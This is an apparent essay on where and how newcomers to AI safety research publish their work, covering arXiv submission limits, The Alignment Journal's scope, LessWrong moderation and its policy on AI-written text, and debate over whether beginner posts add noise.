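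The latest restriction, announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), allows each submitter only two submissions per calendar month from 1 October. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions that September, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and called the limit a stopgap while it improved its moderation. Submitters can have no more than three papers in progress at once. According to a summary by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits don't.

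Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace of published science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have instead of how much science people are doing. That could matter a lot to someone who runs AI agents overnight and has a new result every few days. A newcomer with one paper will rarely notice the limit, and has more reason to worry about arXiv's complaint, which Gault quotes, that it is receiving more "thin papers of narrow scope". Many 25-hour projects would fit that description.

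### The new alignment journal

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are leading the launch of *The Alignment Journal*, a peer-reviewed journal for research on the scientific foundations of alignment. Around September 2026, they were inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

The journal is unlikely to suit most first projects. It welcomes negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, but a paper's main claim has to matter beyond any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors say they will usually reject model evaluations, benchmarks and interpretability findings without review if they lack a theoretical or conceptual advance. They would probably reject Wiryadi's Indonesian probes and Srivatsan's test of DeepSeek-R1 for this reason. Authors must normally also post a preprint on arXiv or one of four other servers,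 so most will have to meet that server's rules first.

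## How readers and moderators receive the posts

Publishing on LessWrong is much easier than publishing in a journal, but a moderator still has to approve a first post. The site's lead moderator explains in the *New User’s Guide to LessWrong* that the team reads every new user's first post and first comment before either goes live. Moderators then monitor the next few submissions before giving the user fuller approval.

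### What moderators turn away

LessWrong holds AI posts to a higher standard than posts on most other subjects because so many newcomers want to write about AI. In 2023 the moderators listed their standard reasons for rejection in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. They reject AI posts that are too basic, ignore earlier discussion of the same question, or contain muddled reasoning. They also reject long posts whose opening doesn't make the point clear, and some posts copied from a personal blog that don't seem written for LessWrong's readers.

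A replication has a reasonable chance under these rules, because new evidence is one of the things moderators look for. Marta's post gives a number in its opening lines and links to the test she questions. A reflection on an earlier BlueDot course seems much more likely to strike a moderator as introductory.

Length also counts against a newcomer. Moderators see several AI essays a day and can't study each one, so they tell rejected authors to try again with something short that makes their strongest argument. Someone who has written a 20-page report for a course should probably post two pages and link to the rest.

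The moderators reject weak posts rather than leaving readers to vote them down, because many people would open a bad post before the votes buried it, and it could still turn up in search results. They admit that their judgement is fallible and that they often disagree with each other, so they publish rejected posts on a public page, without the usernames. An author who thinks a rejection was wrong can message them.

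They also argue that rejection makes posting less frightening, since the worst outcome is now a note from a moderator instead of downvotes from many strangers. That seems right for a first post. People who are still nervous can describe their idea in one of the site's open threads, where standards are much lower, and ask whether anyone has already done it.

Moderators have given only rough figures for how much they reject. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon described processing about 30 users each morning and rejecting more than half of them, probably more than three quarters, as AI "slop". A colleague's table pointed to a lower average of about eight, up from less than one in the past. Raemon suspected that the job feels bigger because moderators put it off and users pile up. Neither figure shows how likely a careful newcomer is to be accepted, because the queue consists largely of chatbot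 essays.

### Text written with AI

Sprint participants are especially likely to break the rules on AI-written text, because they already use AI for their code and may also use it for the write-up. A note on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from including any AI text output.

LessWrong's policy, announced by March 2026 in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, gives established users more freedom. They can include AI text if they put it in a labelled block that names the model. This rule also covers model drafts that a person edited and human drafts that a model substantially revised. It exempts code, light edits, and prose that people write themselves after using a model for research. Software scores each post for signs of AI writing and rejects those above a threshold, which the moderators said they would lower.

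The hard part is telling a light edit from a heavy one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, drew the line somewhere between a model suggesting changes to a few scattered sentences and one rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs.

Nanda asked in the comments how the rules applied to his posts. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose using samples of his past writing, and then edits the result. He thought he would have to label several popular posts, including his guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher, and that readers would take the label as a sign of slop. The moderators told him the posts were fine, and one reported that they all scored zero on the detector. A newcomer who uses the same method can't count on the same answer, because the rule for first posts is stricter and the moderators have no earlier work to consider.

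The moderators' main reason for the policy is that readers treat a post as the author's testimony. If someone asks why you are so confident in a claim, you should be able to explain why, and saying that a model wrote the sentence doesn't do that. This matters a great deal in a research post because a model editing Marta's prose could easily change "in the one model I tested" to "in newer models", which is a different finding.

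Raemon would go further than the policy, and thinks more than 75 per cent of LessWrong's users are making a mistake if they give language models a significant part in their writing. Another commenter's experience supports this. Two thirds of the way through a long series of posts, the commenter was using Claude to clean up dictated drafts and reported that the results were about as good as their normal writing. In an update on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the same person called the transcripts "basically useless" and said they were rewriting everything by hand. The explanations would have made sense to the commenter three months earlier but to hardly anyone else, and the smooth prose probably made the gaps harder to spot.

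Some newcomers have the opposite worry, that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. One software engineer moving into AI safety posted an update on the EA Forum along with Claude's rewrite of it, and asked which version people preferred. He wanted to write quickly without earning a reputation for either poor communication or slop. Claude's version had a subtitle about going from imposter syndrome to clarity and opened many paragraphs with a small moral, the kind of writing that now makes many readers stop reading.

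If LessWrong wrongly rejects a post as AI-written, the author can message the moderators and try to convince them otherwise. Rough notes and earlier drafts should help. Concrete details may help too, such as what the author expected before running the experiment and which bug took an evening to fix, though they may not change the score from a detector that responds to style.

The moderators advise people who aren't fluent in English to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation, which they say usually doesn't set off the detectors. This advice is hard to reconcile with a ban on all AI text in first posts, so it would be sensible to ask a moderator before submitting.

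### After approval

Once a post is live, readers' votes largely determine how many other people see it. Votes from users with more karma count for more, and anyone can cast a strong vote, which carries extra weight. On comments, readers vote separately on quality and on whether they agree, so a useful objection can score well on quality even when most people think it's wrong. A user whose total karma goes negative, or who has several submissions in a row downvoted, goes back to the moderators for review and may have to wait longer between posts.

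LessWrong also forbids users from soliciting extra upvotes. A sprint group of eight people publishing in the same week could easily break this rule by agreeing to upvote each other. Asking the group to read and comment on a post is not soliciting upvotes, and it is more useful.

Newcomers usually get a post onto the Alignment Forum by publishing it on LessWrong and having a moderator or Alignment Forum member promote it. An author who has already sent a draft to a member could ask that member whether it belongs there.

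### How much feedback authors get

Several projects on BlueDot Impact's list of 2026 posts would be good tests of whether publishing brings feedback. One audits ELEPHANT, a benchmark for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Another reproduces a study by FAR.AI, a research non-profit, of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. The original researchers have an obvious reason to reply to both projects, since each rechecks their work. Wiryadi's Indonesian probes are a harder test because they extend a method without challenging anyone.

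BlueDot's list gives only the projects' titles, with no scores, comments or corrections, so it is evidence that people finished and published something, but not that a reader improved it. Even full records for three or four projects would show only a range of outcomes, not an average, and those outcomes would probably be better than usual because BlueDot tends to feature its better projects.

The comments on BlueDot Impact's guide, which promises engineers feedback, are a small example of the responses a post can attract. One reader wrote "Excellent". Another asked whether there was a list of research code worth repairing, and made the good criticism that choosing a paper could use up much of the time set aside for the project.

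Informal posts can get a better reception. Around the start of 2024, a researcher who had just joined an alignment programme posted *Part 2*, a rant about research culture, as a LessWrong shortform, a brief note that the site promotes less than a full post. One person agreed and suggested asking how to test the hardest part of a problem early. Another disagreed, arguing that experiments aren't always possible and that the forum's writers weren't discouraging anyone from building on earlier work. Both replies gave the author something to think about, though it's easier to respond to an opinion about research culture than to check someone's code.

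Feedback within a course isn't always expert either. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reported that some BlueDot participants found their group's comments useful, while others found that their peers worked in different areas and lacked the relevant expertise. Some also thought the sessions left too little time for comments. Participants most often valued the sessions for making them set a weekly goal. The judges also sent feedback on the finished projects, which is more than many forum posts receive.

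### Whether beginners' posts add noise

Critics of the advice to publish raise the serious objection that weak posts harm other people more than they help the author. If 200 people each spend ten minutes on a worthless post, they lose 33 hours in total, compared with 25 hours for the whole sprint project. Some of these posts repeat work that experienced readers already know. Others report false results, which people may keep citing even after a correction. The author also ends up with a bad post under their name.

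Much of the harm from AI-generated posts may fall on other newcomers. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complained of finding 15 to 20 new posts a day, mostly from brand-new users and with a single upvote. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance, but had learned that a long, complicated post from a new account was usually AI-generated and a waste of time. A careful beginner's post would look just like the others in the list of titles.

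AI makes this worse because a post is now weaker evidence of its author's effort. One commenter in the same discussion argued that a post used to take much longer to write than to read, so readers could assume its author thought the idea was worth some trouble. With AI, someone can now produce an essay in less time than it takes to read one.

BlueDot's figures give some idea of how much weak work a course produces, though they are now two years old. Half the participants in the June 2024 course submitted a project, and BlueDot rated 56 per cent of the submissions as high-quality, so 22 of every 100 participants submitted a project that didn't earn that rating. The ratings are BlueDot's own, and submitting a project to BlueDot didn't mean posting it on LessWrong, so nobody can tell from these figures how many weak posts reached the forum.

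The comparison with BlueDot's previous course is more encouraging. In March 2024, 36 per cent of participants submitted a project and 42 per cent of those projects were high-quality, or about 15 good projects and 21 weaker ones per 100 participants. By June, the rate of good projects had almost doubled, while the rate of weaker ones had barely changed. Jones thinks changes to the project phase, such as templates for the proposal and write-up, weekly goals and examples of strong projects, may have kept more people going. BlueDot began hiring judges more formally in June, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. Still, if the improvement is real, more people can finish projects without producing much more weak work.

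Defenders of open posting say votes already deal with the problem. One argued on the EA Forum that a post that is hard to assess will get little karma, so few people will see it and it will do little harm. This is mostly true of obviously bad posts, but someone has to read a post before voting on it, and the complaints come from the people who look through new posts from strangers. LessWrong moves much of this work to its moderators. The EA Forum uses a detector called Pangram to label suspected AI text and sometimes takes poor posts off the front page, but its team prefers to decide case by case because some people use AI well.

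Moderators and readers are also better at catching bad writing than bad results. Suppose Marta had published her first result, a 6-point effect, in a clear post with a tidy chart and a sensible list of limitations. A moderator would probably have approved it and readers might well have upvoted it, because the error was in a line of code that neither had a reason to open. Checking the code before publication, as she did, protects readers from such mistakes much better than karma does.

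Authors can also publish in ways that take less of other people's time. A newcomer with a small result can write three paragraphs in a shortform and link to the code, or put the full account on a personal blog and mention it only to people who might care. If 50 people each spend two minutes on the short version, that is less than two hours in total. This seems the best approach for most practice projects, and the author loses little beyond some visibility.

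BlueDot's reassurance that most posts go unnoticed is also a reply to the objection, since a post can't mislead people or waste their time if they don't read it. But an unread post doesn't get corrected either, which weakens the promise of feedback.

Stricter standards can also put off people whose work would have been useful. In the EA Forum discussion, someone who had been in the community for six years or more and was working over 60 hours a week said they often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not writing it up at all. The hostility to AI text had made them less willing to post.

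*Part 2* complains about a different kind of pressure. Its author had absorbed from LessWrong the idea that serious researchers work out how to align a superintelligence from scratch, and that ordinary experiments are a way of avoiding the hard problem. The author admits that nobody may have meant this. In practice, the idea led to doing nothing, or to work only loosely related to AI risk. The author's view changed after watching alignment researchers rely heavily on earlier papers, run experiments and make modest improvements. A beginner who reruns a published test is doing the same kind of work on a smaller scale.

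The same writer describes how good advice can make a beginner quit. Someone mentions that they have started exercising, an expert explains everything wrong with their routine, and the beginner gives up. A commenter objected that a different beginner would want exactly those technical details, and that the expert often can't tell which kind of beginner they are talking to. Authors can help by saying at the top of the post what feedback they want, for example on whether the statistics are right or whether someone has already run the experiment.
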